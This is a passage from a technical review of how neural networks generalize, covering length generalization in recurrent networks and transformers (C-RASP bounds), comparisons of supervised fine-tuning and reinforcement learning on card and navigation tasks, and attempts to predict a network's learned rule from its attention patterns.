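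The merging follows from the smoothness of the network's functions. The strings 0 and 11 both contain an even number of ones, so they require the same answer now and after any continuation. Suppose the network already answers correctly after 0 but not after 11. Moving the vector for 11 toward the vector for 0 also moves its output toward the correct answer, and gradient descent may find this the quickest way to lower the loss. In a simplified model, two nearby states merge if they require the same answers after every shared continuation and

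*C* < *N* · *G*^(*n* − *m*).

*N* is the number of shared continuations in the training data, *n* is the length of the shortest of these, and *m* is the length of the shorter of the two strings. *G*, which is below 1, is the scale of the initial weights, and *C* is a constant that depends on the architecture. Merging therefore requires enough data, small initial weights and long enough strings.

The experiments fit this account. In all 103,460 pairs of states that merged, both states led to the same future answers. When van Rossem and Saxe varied the amount of data and the initial weights, every network fitted its training set, but accuracy on strings of 100 symbols jumped from 50% to 100%. The trained network had more than two states, because some equivalent states never merged, but its machine reduced to the one in the table. Networks trained on randomly generated machines gave similar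 results.

The model has no weight decay, so replacing stored answers with a rule in this way doesn't require it. The process relies on recurrence, which lets a later step return to an earlier state. A one-layer transformer trained on modular subtraction showed no clear merging in its hidden layer, although its attention patterns did merge.

### Short programs as a predictor for transformers

Transformers generalize to longer inputs on some tasks but not others. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) conjectured that they generalize when a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length. RASP-L is a restricted version of RASP, a programming language whose operations imitate those of a transformer. In *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization*, Fan, Du and colleagues (2024) list counting, sorting and copying sequences without repeated tokens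 among the tasks that have such a program. Nobody knew of one for addition, parity or copying sequences with repeated tokens, and transformers struggled with longer inputs on all three. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues also used the conjecture to achieve strong length generalization on addition and parity, which earlier transformers trained from scratch had not managed.

A transformer might not learn a task in training even if a short program shows that it could do the task. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) raises this objection, arguing that a large network with random initial weights mixes many computations chaotically and may not easily find the right one. The original conjecture also had a practical weakness, because failing to find a program doesn't prove that none exists.

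C-RASP, short for Counting RASP, has a precise definition that addresses the second problem. A program can count how many positions so far meet a condition, compare weighted sums of such counts, and combine the results with "and", "or" and "not". Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, give a program for brackets nested at most four deep. If *o* and *c* are the numbers of opening and closing brackets so far, it checks three conditions:

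- *o* − *c* is at least 0 at every position.
- *o* − *c* is at most 4 at every position.
- *o* = *c* at the end.

The string ")(" fails because *o* − *c* is −1 after its first symbol. A program that checked only the last condition would accept it. The bracket networks from an earlier section that behaved as if they were only counting also accepted it.

No C-RASP program can compute parity. A C-RASP program can count the ones in a string, but it has no operation for finding a remainder. It could compare the count with 0, 2, 4 and so on, but that list would never end if strings can be any length.

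*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proves that an idealized learner eventually generalizes to longer inputs on tasks with a C-RASP program. This learner fits all the data up to some length and selects for simple transformers, including ones whose parameters need few digits. Selecting for few digits is necessary because parameters with unlimited precision allow uncountably many functions, and no finite amount of data could single out one of them. The theorem doesn't cover gradient descent, so the evidence for ordinary training comes from experiments.

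### Which regular languages carry over?

A regular language is a set of strings that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognize. In *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026) found a procedure that decides whether a given regular language has a C-RASP program. The answer can depend on small details. Transformers generalize to longer strings in the language built from the blocks "ab" and "bbaa", but fail to do so in the language built from "ab" and "aabb", which has no C-RASP program.

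In one study, transformers were trained on strings of up to 50 symbols from 125 regular languages and tested on strings of up to 500. Accuracy stayed close to perfect for languages with a C-RASP program and fell soon after length 50 for the others. A repeat with 100 of the languages and ten times as much data showed the same pattern.

These results show what training can achieve under favorable conditions more than what it usually achieves. For each language, the researchers chose the network settings that did best on long strings, then tried up to 1,000 random starting points to find five networks that were perfect at the training lengths. They also removed position information from the input. The failures are therefore stronger evidence than the successes, because even this much searching found no network that generalized in those cases.

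*Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models* (Li and Cotterell, 2025) reached a more pessimistic conclusion, proving that transformers with fixed numerical precision can recognize only languages whose recognizing machine never returns to a state after leaving it. A machine that checks whether a string contains an "a" meets this condition because it changes state once and stays there, but a machine for brackets fails it because it returns to its starting state after every complete pair. In the paper's experiments, transformers trained on strings of up to 40 symbols generalized perfectly to lengths of 41 to 500 on languages inside this class and always made errors on those outside it.

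The theories make different assumptions about rounding. C-RASP corresponds to transformers that have fixed precision everywhere except in attention. Li and Cotterell round inside attention too, so a head that spreads its attention evenly over enough positions can no longer count, because each weight rounds to zero. This difference matters for strings of unlimited length but doesn't settle what happens at length 500. Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* that, for strings up to any fixed length, every C-RASP program has a moderately larger equivalent in the more restricted class.

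The conflict between the experimental results probably has more to do with training. Yang, Veseli and colleagues point out that Li and Cotterell tested only three of the languages on which the theories disagree. The tasks also differed, since Li and Cotterell trained networks to classify whole strings as valid or invalid, while most experiments that support C-RASP use next-token prediction. Yang, Veseli and colleagues used a closely related task, in which the network predicts the machine's state after every symbol. A string of 50 symbols then provides about 50 training signals instead of one, and these signals include information about the intermediate steps. Li and Cotterell proved that the same limits apply to classifiers and language models, so in their theory the task cannot change what a transformer can represent. The task could still change what the transformer learns, and a direct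 test would train the same networks on the same languages with both kinds of task.

### How long the training inputs must be

Even when a task has a C-RASP program, the training strings may be too short for a model to learn it. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues cite earlier work in which models with 50 million to 3 billion parameters trained on 15-digit addition could not add 20-digit numbers. Models trained on 30-digit addition could generalize to 60 digits.

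Ideally, one could calculate a sufficient training length from the size of the program. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues proved that no algorithm can do this for C-RASP in general, even for programs that correspond to two-layer transformers. The argument runs as follows:

- Suppose an algorithm could calculate a length *N* such that any two different programs up to a given size disagree on some string of at most *N* symbols.
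- To find out whether a program accepts any string at all, one could then compare it with a program that accepts nothing, on every string up to length *N*.
- A C-RASP program can check whether the letter counts in a string solve an equation, for example whether the number of x's times the number of y's equals the number of z's.
- The comparison would therefore reveal whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers, and mathematicians have proved that no algorithm can decide this for all such equations.

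The necessary length therefore grows faster than any computable function of program size. This growth applies to the worst programs of each size, and many useful programs may need only short strings. The proof also assumes that the learner sees every string up to the chosen length and fits them all perfectly, so the difficulty doesn't come from scarce data or poor training.

C-RASP₊ is a restricted class of programs that allows only positive weights in its sums and corresponds to transformers with fixed precision throughout. For this class, there is a bound on how long the training strings must be to guarantee that a learned rule carries over to longer inputs. Strings of length exponential in the program's size are enough, and in the worst case at least one string that long is necessary.

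A training set with every string of exponential length would need a doubly exponential number of examples. Zetzsche and colleagues reduced this to an exponential number by compressing the strings. For example, a string of 1,000 a's can be described as "a, 1,000 times". If two programs in the restricted class differ, they differ on some string with a short description of this kind, so the training set needs only strings that have one.

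This also helps explain an apparent exception to the C-RASP conjecture. Parity with at most 50 ones has a C-RASP program, because the program only has to list the even numbers up to 50, but transformers still don't generalize on it. The program grows with the number of ones allowed, and the upper bound on the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the program's size. Checking whether a string has more than 50 ones needs a much smaller program, which only has to store the number 50, and transformers generalized much better on that task. The upper bound can't prove that parity needs so many examples, but it is consistent with these results.

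### A few long strings or many short ones

Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, combined the number of training strings and their length in a single bound, again for transformers with fixed precision. If a network fits *N* random strings of up to *K* symbols, then with high probability its error rate on longer strings is at most

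*A* / (*N* · *a*(*K*)).

*A* depends on the size of the networks and the confidence required. *a*(*K*) is based on a machine that reads a string and tracks whether the learned and correct functions disagree. The machine moves through a chain of at most *C* states and never goes back. With *s* possible symbols, a random symbol moves it forward with a probability of at least 1/*s*. *a*(*K*) is the probability of at least *C* forward moves in *K* steps if each step has a 1/*s* chance of moving the machine forward. A string that ends with fewer forward moves may provide little information about how the functions behave on long inputs.

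For two symbols and a chain of ten states, the bound gives these requirements, compared with training on strings of up to 40 symbols:

| Maximum length *K* | *a*(*K*) | Strings needed | Total symbols needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | no guarantee | no guarantee |
| 10 | 0.1% | 1,024 times as many | 256 times as many |
| 15 | 15% | 6.6 times as many | 2.5 times as many |
| 20 | 59% | 1.7 times as many | 0.85 times as many |
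| 40 | almost 100% | the same | the same |

Just above the threshold, slightly longer strings remove the need for a huge number of examples, but adding more length soon stops helping. Henry and colleagues found the same pattern in trained transformers, for instance when the task was to check whether all 15 letters of an alphabet had appeared. More complex tasks needed more and longer strings, but the size of the trained network had relatively little effect. The theory describes this trade-off but can't be used to locate the threshold for actual models, because its constants are too large to give realistic numbers.

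### Exact matches and graded distances

In *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound*, He and Wu (2026) ask what information a procedure can use and still work on longer inputs. One way to reverse a string is to store each symbol under its position and look up the positions in reverse, but position 41 is new to a network trained on 40 symbols. Another way is to move a counter up for each symbol read and down for each answer, and to retrieve the symbol stored when the counter last had the same value. This second method only checks whether two values match, and a match means the same thing at any length.

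He and Wu built a memory that works in the second way, as a model of spatial memory in the brain, and trained a small recurrent network to control it. The network moves the counters and receives the stored records, but it never receives the counter values. The training strings had up to 40 symbols. Of the 30 runs that fitted these lengths, 27 also scored at least 99% on average at lengths 41 to 500. None of the 19 transformer runs that fitted the training lengths did. Much of this success comes from the design of the memory, which He and Wu built by hand, a case of algorithmic alignment.

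Further experiments changed one condition at a time, with three runs on each of five tasks:

| Condition | Runs that fitted the training lengths | Accuracy of those runs at length 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Lookups average over nearby counter values | 15 of 15 | 48% to 71% on the four tasks that need the memory |
| Exact lookups, no noise added to the network in training | 14 of 15 | above 99% in every run |

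Averaging makes each lookup depend on a graded distance between counter values, and these distances grow with the input. The fifth task, modular arithmetic, needs no memory and was unaffected. With exact lookups, the only run that failed was on binary addition, and it had not fitted its training data either. Every network with exact lookups that fitted the short strings had therefore learned a procedure that still worked at length 500. With graded lookups, a good fit to the short strings did little to predict performance on longer ones.

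He and Wu also gave some networks the step number as an extra input. To see whether a network relied on it, they gave strings of ordinary length the step numbers of longer ones. The answers hardly changed on reversal, duplication and stack operations, where accuracy at length 500 was 100%. On modular arithmetic, 33% to 55% of the answers changed, and accuracy at length 500 fell to between 29% and 67%. This test therefore revealed reliance on the step number without any long strings.

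Even with exact matching, networks need enough training. Networks trained on binary addition with up to ten symbols fitted their data but scored only 72% to 83% at lengths 41 to 500. Those trained with up to 20 symbols scored 97.5% or more. Reversal needed far less training, and networks trained on at most five symbols reversed a string of a million symbols without error once the researchers had given them larger counters.

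### What written intermediate steps change

Some tasks have a C-RASP program only if the program can write out intermediate steps. Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) show this for parity, the task of deciding whether the number of ones in an input is even or odd, in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers*. Their program alternates between "even" and "odd" and stops when it has written one more word than there are ones in the input. For 1101, it writes "even, odd, even, odd", and the last word is the answer. To choose the next word, the program needs only the previous word and a comparison of two counts, so it never has to find a remainder.

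In principle, a transformer that writes intermediate steps can carry out any computation. But Kraus and colleagues prove that if the set of symbols is fixed and the method must carry over to longer inputs, it can solve only problems in TC⁰, a class of highly parallel computations that transformers are already limited to when they write no steps. This class includes parity, but probably not tracking the order of five objects through a long series of swaps.

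In long written work, it is hard to copy arbitrary strings and to find the latest value of something that has changed several times. Kraus and colleagues solve the copying problem with signposts, unique tokens that mark each place in memory. To make the latest value easier to find, they record every change with its old and new value. If a variable goes from 0 to 1, back to 0 and then to 1 again, the record contains two changes to 1 and one change away from it. Because there are more changes to 1 than away from it, the current value is 1, wherever the latest change appears in the record.

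With signposts and records of changes, an idealized learner can generalize to longer runs of any computation, but longer problems need more signposts, so the vocabulary must grow. In experiments, transformers trained from scratch to write intermediate steps did not generalize to longer inputs on parity, logical formulas or reordering objects. Adding signposts and records of changes improved the results. Prompts that used the same formats also helped existing language models with up to 70 billion parameters.

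## Fine-tuning on worked examples and training by reward

Most of the networks in the last two sections learned one task from scratch. After pretraining a language model, developers usually train it further with worked examples, rewards or both. An influential 2025 experiment suggested that a model memorizes when trained on worked examples but learns general rules when trained with rewards.

### Two ways to train a model further

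Supervised fine-tuning uses questions paired with example answers. Training raises the probability of each example answer one token at a time. For a question *x* and an answer with tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, the loss is

−Σ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁).

A different answer gets no credit, even if it is also correct.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and a program scores them. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. A common method, GRPO, samples several answers to the same question and compares each reward *r* with the rest of the group:

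advantage = (*r* − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Suppose two of eight answers are correct and get a reward of 1, while the others get 0. Each correct answer then has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are wrong, they all get the same reward, so the model learns nothing from that question. Reinforcement learning therefore needs a model that already succeeds some of the time.

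### Cards and directions that change after training

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on the 11-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. Both started from the same briefly fine-tuned model and used the same amount of computation.

One task was a card game in which the model had to combine four cards into a formula that equals 24. During training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10. In the test, they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt included these values. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025), a follow-up on the same game, gives the example of an ace, a 3, a king and a 6. Under the training rule, a solution is (10 × 3) − (6 ÷ 1). Under the test rule, it is (6 × (13 − 1)) ÷ 3.

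The other task was to follow written directions through a city. The model chose compass directions such as "north" in training and relative ones such as "left" in the test. Both tasks had a text version and an image version. These are the results under the changed rules, in percent:

| Task | Before further training | After reinforcement learning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
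| Card game, images | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |

Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on every task, while fine-tuning lowered it. But the gains from reinforcement learning were small in the card game, where the model still failed on 85% of the text hands. The navigation figures are for single steps. In the image version, the model got no more than 1% of whole routes right with either method.

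Chu and colleagues also changed what the model saw while keeping the rules the same. The success rate on routes in new cities rose from 16.7% to 77.8% with reinforcement learning and fell to 11.1% with fine-tuning. That test had only 18 routes, so the model completed 11 more routes after reinforcement learning and one fewer after fine-tuning.

The experiment by Chu and colleagues doesn't test whether a fine-tuned model contains a lookup table, because they define memorization as producing near-exact copies of training examples in the output. Their definition explicitly excludes copies of the data inside the model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) nonetheless presents the experiment as a clear answer to whether each method teaches a model rules or makes it memorize.

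Reinforcement learning also had limits in these experiments. Without any fine-tuning first, every run failed because the model's answers were too disorganized to score. Reinforcement learning also could not restore accuracy under the changed rules when it started from a heavily overfitted model. The gain was 0.5 percentage points when the model had one attempt at each hand and 6 when it had ten, with feedback after each attempt.

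To test whether the training data caused the memorization, the researchers fine-tuned a model on examples that included mistakes and feedback. Accuracy under the new card rule still fell, and they concluded that fine-tuning itself causes memorization. But the examples varied the attempts while keeping the rule the same, and varying the rule turned out to matter more.

### Playing well by the old rule

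*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* is an October 2025 reply by Lin, Sang and colleagues. They used the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, and renamed the moves in Sokoban, for example from "up" to "1". Fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B mostly failed under the new rules, as fine-tuned models had in the original study.

A model can fail this kind of test because it can't do the task or because it ignores the new instruction. To tell which, Lin and colleagues gave models the new instruction but scored their answers by the old rule. Llama had solved 71% of hands under the training rule and none when face cards counted as 5. When those failed answers were scored by the old rule, 68% were correct. In Sokoban, the two models scored 90% and 93% by the old rule. In these cases, the models could still do the task but ignored the changed instruction.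 Qwen was an exception in the card game, where it scored 23% by the new rule and 1% by the old one, so its failures there must have another cause.

Every training prompt gave the same rule, so "a king counts as 10" and "a king counts as whatever value the prompt gives" fit the training data equally well. In the same way, counting and nesting both fit the bracket data in an earlier section. A model that always counts a king as 10 has learned a rule, but not the intended one.

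The remedy was to vary the rule during training, with face cards worth 7, 8, 9 or 10. Lin and colleagues also tried examples with written reasoning. These are Llama's results in the card game, in percent:

| Training | Face cards count as 10 | Face cards count as 5 | Face cards count as 11, 12, 13 | A number from 14 to 19 | Five cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 71 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
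| Answers only, varied rules | 82 | 64 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Written reasoning | 96 | 91 | 86 | 80 | 18 |
| Written reasoning, varied rules | 97 | 93 | 89 | 82 | 23 |
| Reinforcement learning | 92 | 87 | 76 | 65 | 37 |

Training on varied rules alone taught the model to read the instruction, but hardly helped it with the values in the original test. That test changes the rule and also requires arithmetic with numbers above 10, which never appear on the cards in training.

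Stored answers would also produce the results in the second row. When face cards count as 5, every hand becomes one of only 715 sets of four numbers from 1 to 10. The model trained on 10,000 examples, so it could have translated the cards and recalled a stored solution. A model that was bad at arithmetic with larger numbers would give similar results, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

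Written reasoning helped with the larger numbers, and in the card game it made varied rules almost unnecessary. Sokoban required both written reasoning and variation in training. With reasoning alone, Llama solved 21% to 43% of puzzles with renamed moves, compared with 95% to 99% when the names also varied in training.

Another remedy was to penalize moving the parameters away from their pre-fine-tuning values. In Sokoban, the strongest penalty raised Llama's scores with renamed moves from zero to between 48% and 67%, but lowered its score with the original names from 92% to 77%.

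These results are good evidence that fine-tuning can generalize to changed rules, but weaker evidence that it can replace reinforcement learning, because the examples of written reasoning came from a model that had been trained by reinforcement learning on the same tasks. Lin and colleagues also chose the version of each model with the highest average score on the tests, including the changed ones, which makes all the figures somewhat optimistic.

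### Stopping too early

Some failures of fine-tuning may come from stopping too early. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, fine-tuned models on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long written reasoning and tested them on other subjects. After one pass through the data, Qwen3-14B had improved at mathematics but gained little elsewhere and got worse on some tests. Over eight passes, scores on several other subjects first fell, then recovered and ended above where they started.

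The content of the examples mattered less than one might expect. Training on a simple arithmetic game similar to the card game raised the same model's score on graduate-level science questions from 44% to 53%. The game contains no science, so the model probably learned habits such as checking its work and abandoning approaches that fail. Training on short human-written solutions of mixed quality lowered the science score to 38%. A much smaller model gained little or nothing from the good examples. The training that improved reasoning also made models more likely to comply with harmful requests.

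The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that poor generalization after fine-tuning may result more from unfavorable training conditions than from an inherent inability to generalize.

### Giving both methods the same number of answers

Reinforcement learning usually sees more answers per question than fine-tuning does. In November 2026, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, corrected for this difference. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and measured its average score on 12 tests of other kinds of reasoning. Reinforcement learning, with eight answers per problem, raised the average from 33.8 to 43.8. Fine-tuning gave these averages:

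| Source of the example answers | One correct answer per problem | As many answers as in reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, a stronger model | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| The model trained by reinforcement learning | 38.7 | 43.7 |
| 90% from the trained model, 10% from Qwen3-14B | 38.7 | 44.4 |

The larger data sets had about 138,000 answers, and more than two thirds of them were wrong. The wrong answers were still useful, probably because most of their intermediate steps were correct. Replacing about 10,000 wrong answers with new correct ones did not improve the average. Repeating a smaller set of answers for the same amount of computation gave worse results, so the number of different answers mattered.

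Hou and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can generalize better than reinforcement learning, but the averages of 44.4 and 43.8 are too close to support more than a tie. Each average has a standard error of about 0.4, which doesn't include the variation between training runs. On a second model, the averages were 42.6 and 42.5.

Some of the original gap may also have little to do with reasoning. With one answer per problem from the trained model, two closely related tests account for about three quarters of fine-tuning's disadvantage. The model fine-tuned on Qwen3-14B's answers scored 1.1% on one of them, which has ten choices per question. Random guessing would score about 10%, so the model probably often failed to give its answer in the expected format.

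### Rare solution methods

Hou and colleagues think that more answers per problem help because they include more of the rare methods for solving it. They had a language model label the methods in the training answers, which produced a list of 138, from modular arithmetic to proof by contradiction. Data sets with more answers per problem contained more of the rare methods, and models trained on them used those methods more often on other subjects.

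When the researchers left answers that used rare methods out of the training data, the number of correct test answers using such methods fell from 108 to 40 on one test and from 84 to 21 on another. The training data therefore affect which methods a model uses. The counts don't show how much rare methods contribute to the overall score, since a model could have solved some of the same questions in a more common way.

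A theorem in the same paper describes when rare methods are lost. Each question has *K* correct answers, one for each solution method, and each method has its own clue in the prompt. Training prompts mix the clues for many methods. A test prompt contains only one clue, along with filler, and only the matching answer is correct. The theorem makes strong simplifying assumptions:

- The network has a single attention layer, and training changes only how much attention it pays to each clue.
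- The rest of the network already links every clue to its answer.
- The vectors for different clues and filler words have no overlap.
- Training consists of one large update.
- In the fine-tuning data, one method per question is common and all the others are rare.

For large *K*, a model trained by reinforcement learning answers test prompts almost perfectly, whichever method they require. A fine-tuned model does equally well on prompts whose method makes up at least 1/log *K* of the example answers. If the method's share is 1/*K* or less, the fine-tuned model assigns the correct answer a probability of at most one half. The theorem does not cover shares between these limits.

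Fine-tuning strengthens attention to a clue according to how often its answer appears, so the clue for a rare method gets no more attention than the filler. Reinforcement learning rewards every correct answer equally and strengthens all the clues alike.

With 1,000 methods, the limits would be about 14.5% and 0.1%. At most six methods can each have a 14.5% share of the data, so the guarantee for fine-tuning applies to very few of them. The theorem also doesn't fully explain the experiments, because it depends on a method's share of the data. Collecting more answers from the same source adds examples of a rare method but doesn't necessarily increase its share.

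The theorem also idealizes reinforcement learning by assuming that training takes every possible answer into account. In practice, a model learns only from the answers it produces. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) found a threshold in a game where an agent must sometimes switch from its usual tool to another. Reinforcement learning only strengthened existing habits below the threshold, but above it the agent discovered the alternative and used it under other rules, although those rules all shared one basic pattern.

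### Looking inside the trained models

None of these experiments identifies a lookup table inside a fine-tuned model. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, did examine the internal vectors of models trained by each method on the same data, using a tool that describes several models with one shared list of features. Fine-tuning quickly added many features that the original model hardly used, while reinforcement learning made fewer and milder changes.

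Shi and colleagues looked at questions that Qwen3-4B answered correctly only after reinforcement learning, and found 50 features that were more active on those questions than before training. Switching these features off made the trained model fail on 14% to 46% of the questions, depending on the test. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the trained model had answered all of these questions correctly, so any disturbance could only lower its score. The features also aren't necessarily stored answers, and the researchers acknowledge that their tool may miss important parts of a model.

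### How much is due to the method and how much to the data

The original comparison changed both the training method and the data. The fine-tuned model copied one expert answer per prompt, while the other model learned from many of its own attempts. When later researchers fine-tuned on more varied data, most of the gap between the two methods closed, so fine-tuning does not by itself force a model to memorize.

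Reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee a general rule either. *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained small models on questions about what other people know or believe. Accuracy rose by more than 40 percentage points on some of the tests used in training but did not improve on others. Even a change of format within the same test caused problems.

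The training method still matters when the data are narrow. In the experiments by Chu and colleagues, neither model saw a changed rule in training, but only the fine-tuned model got worse at following changed rules. Reinforcement learning also produces varied answers in the model's own style during training, which fine-tuning needs someone to supply. In the experiments by Hou and colleagues, the best data came mostly from a model already trained with reinforcement learning. The same number of answers from a stronger model alone left fine-tuning about seven points behind.

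## Predicting behavior on new inputs from a network's internals

Data, architecture and training method make some solutions more likely than others, but they don't determine what a particular network has learned. Two networks that differ only in their random starting points can score the same on held-out data and still follow different rules. If researchers could recognize the rule from a network's internals, they could predict how the network will treat unfamiliar inputs before testing it on them.

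### Equal test scores, different rules

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, showed how large such differences can be. They fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the random starting values of the final layer. On held-out examples, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two models agreed on 93.1% of the examples on average.

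The researchers then tested sentences with the subject and object swapped. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", although the words are the same. Accuracy on such pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%. Guessing would score 50%, so even the best models did not handle this construction reliably. A model that predicts implication whenever two sentences share the same words gets all of these pairs wrong, but this heuristic works often enough on ordinary examples that held-out accuracy doesn't reveal it.

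McCoy and colleagues also describe a 2018 experiment with artificial data that fit two rules. It tested 100 networks of each of six types. In some types, almost all the networks followed the same rule. In others, some networks had a strong bias toward one rule and some toward the other.

The 100 BERT models also differ in their parameters. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues found that the models that relied on shared words and those that did better lie in separate basins. A basin is a region of parameter values where the loss is low, and the loss is higher between basins. Identifying the basins sorts the models into two groups, but someone still has to test at least one model to learn which group has the better rule.

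### Bracket strings on which the rules disagree

Li and colleagues created a varied population on purpose when they trained their 270 bracket networks. The table shows how counting and nesting, the two rules that fit the training data, and the first-bracket heuristic treat four strings:

| String | Kind of string | Counting | Nesting | First bracket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | valid, as in training | accept | accept | accept |
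| `()))` | invalid, as in training | reject | reject | accept |
| `())(` | new | accept | reject | accept |
| `)(()` | new | accept | reject | reject |

The counting rule accepts `())(` because it has two opening and two closing brackets, but the nesting rule rejects it because the first three brackets include more closing brackets than opening ones.

The networks had one, two or three layers, two or four attention heads per layer, and one of three weight decay settings, including none. For each combination, Li and colleagues trained 15 networks with different starting weights and data orders. They tested every network on 1,000 strings that had equal totals but broke the nesting rule.

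The networks' outputs on these strings formed three clusters, corresponding to rules based on counting, nesting and the first bracket. The first-bracket cluster contained 18 networks with nearly identical judgments. The researchers see this as support for the view that networks follow one rule or another, with little in between. But the individual scores are less clearly divided. Although 66 networks accepted all the new strings, as the counting rule requires, only three rejected them all and only 28 rejected at least 90%. Many of the three-layer networks fell between the counting and nesting rules.

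### A heuristic that appears only on new inputs

The first-bracket heuristic would be about 75% accurate on strings like those in training, because it accepts all the valid ones but also half of the invalid ones. The 18 networks in the third cluster scored at least 99% on such strings, so they must have classified them in some other way and used the first bracket only for new kinds of strings.

Li and colleagues suggest that these networks contain a vestigial circuit, which helped early in training and remained after the network learned something better. Other parts of the network suppress this circuit on familiar strings but not on new ones.

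Two observations support this explanation. First, all 18 networks had one layer and no weight decay, and they made up 60% of the networks trained that way. Every one-layer network with weight decay learned to count, as expected if weight decay removes a circuit that no longer lowers the training loss. Second, many of the one-layer networks that ended up counting went through a stage where they rejected about 55% of the new strings, the share that begins with a closing bracket. In copies saved at that stage, the judgments almost always followed the first bracket.

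Nobody has located the circuit, so the explanation remains a hypothesis. But the behavior shows that a heuristic with no detectable effect on held-out accuracy can still determine a network's answers to unfamiliar inputs.

### How depth and weight decay affected the rule

The number of layers had a large effect on which rule a network learned, and it also changed the effect of weight decay:

| Layers | Typical behavior on new strings | Rule that weight decay favored |
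|---|---|---|
| 1 | counting or first bracket | counting |
| 2 | closer to nesting | nesting |
| 3 | anything from counting to nearly complete nesting | counting |

If weight decay favors the most efficient circuit, the most efficient rule must depend on the architecture. Neither counting nor nesting is simpler for every network, and Li and colleagues see this as a problem for explanations that treat one rule as always simpler.

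Networks that differed only in their random starting weights, or only in the random order of their training data, could also differ by more than 90 percentage points in the share of new strings they rejected. The number of attention heads made no significant difference.

### Attention patterns that predicted the rule

Li and colleagues then looked for signs of the nesting rule inside the networks, using only familiar strings. Each network produces its answer at a marker after the last bracket, so they measured each head's attention from this marker to each bracket.

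The researchers call a position a violation if the closing brackets outnumber the opening ones up to that point. In `()))`, the third and fourth positions are violations. If a head gives the four brackets 5%, 10%, 30% and 40% of its attention, it separates the two kinds of position, because both violations get more than 20% and both other positions get less. It would also separate them if the violations got the lower shares. The researchers call a head hierarchical if it separates them on at least 80% of the strings that contain both kinds.

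Almost all the hierarchical heads belonged to one of two types:

- **Violation-detecting heads** always pay more attention to violations.
- **Sign-matching heads** pay more attention to violations if the last bracket is a violation, and more attention to the other positions if it is not.

Of the networks with hierarchical heads, 81% had only the sign-matching type, 9% only the violation-detecting type and 8% both.

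These heads were a good sign that a network had learned something close to the nesting rule. Of the two- and three-layer networks with at least one hierarchical head, 96% rejected more than half of the new strings. The absence of such a head was much weaker evidence that a network hadn't learned something close to the rule, because 32% of the networks that rejected more than half of the new strings didn't have one.

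In a stricter test, the researchers predicted the behavior of networks they had set aside. They scored the predictions with AUROC, which here is the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen nesting network above a randomly chosen network of another kind. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect predictor scores 1.

| Information used | Random selection of networks set aside | One combination of depth and weight decay set aside |
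|---|---|---|
| Presence of a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The training settings were the best predictor when the researchers already had results for networks with the same settings. When the combination of settings was new, the settings were little better than guessing, but the attention measures still helped.

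The attention statistics, which include the average position a head attends to and its largest single weight, are defined without reference to nesting. They predicted slightly better than the hierarchical heads, so good prediction didn't depend on understanding what the pattern meant. Using the statistics required a model trained on networks whose behavior was already known, while the hierarchical heads came from an idea about what a network that follows the nesting rule might keep track of.

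### Patterns that work against the rule they predict

Li and colleagues tested whether the hierarchical heads carried out the nesting rule by forcing every head to spread its attention evenly. Networks with violation-detecting heads then rejected fewer of the new strings, as expected if these heads support the rule. Networks with sign-matching heads rejected more, so the sign-matching pattern had been suppressing the rule, even though its presence predicted that a network would follow it. Two other forms of ablation, including one that changed a single head at a time, gave the same result.

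This finding depends on sorting the heads by their behavior on the new strings. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings consistently favored violations on new ones. When the researchers instead sorted heads by their behavior on familiar strings, disabling either type tended to weaken the nesting rule. The heads behind the predictions are therefore not exactly the same as the heads that suppress the rule, although both ways of sorting predicted nesting.

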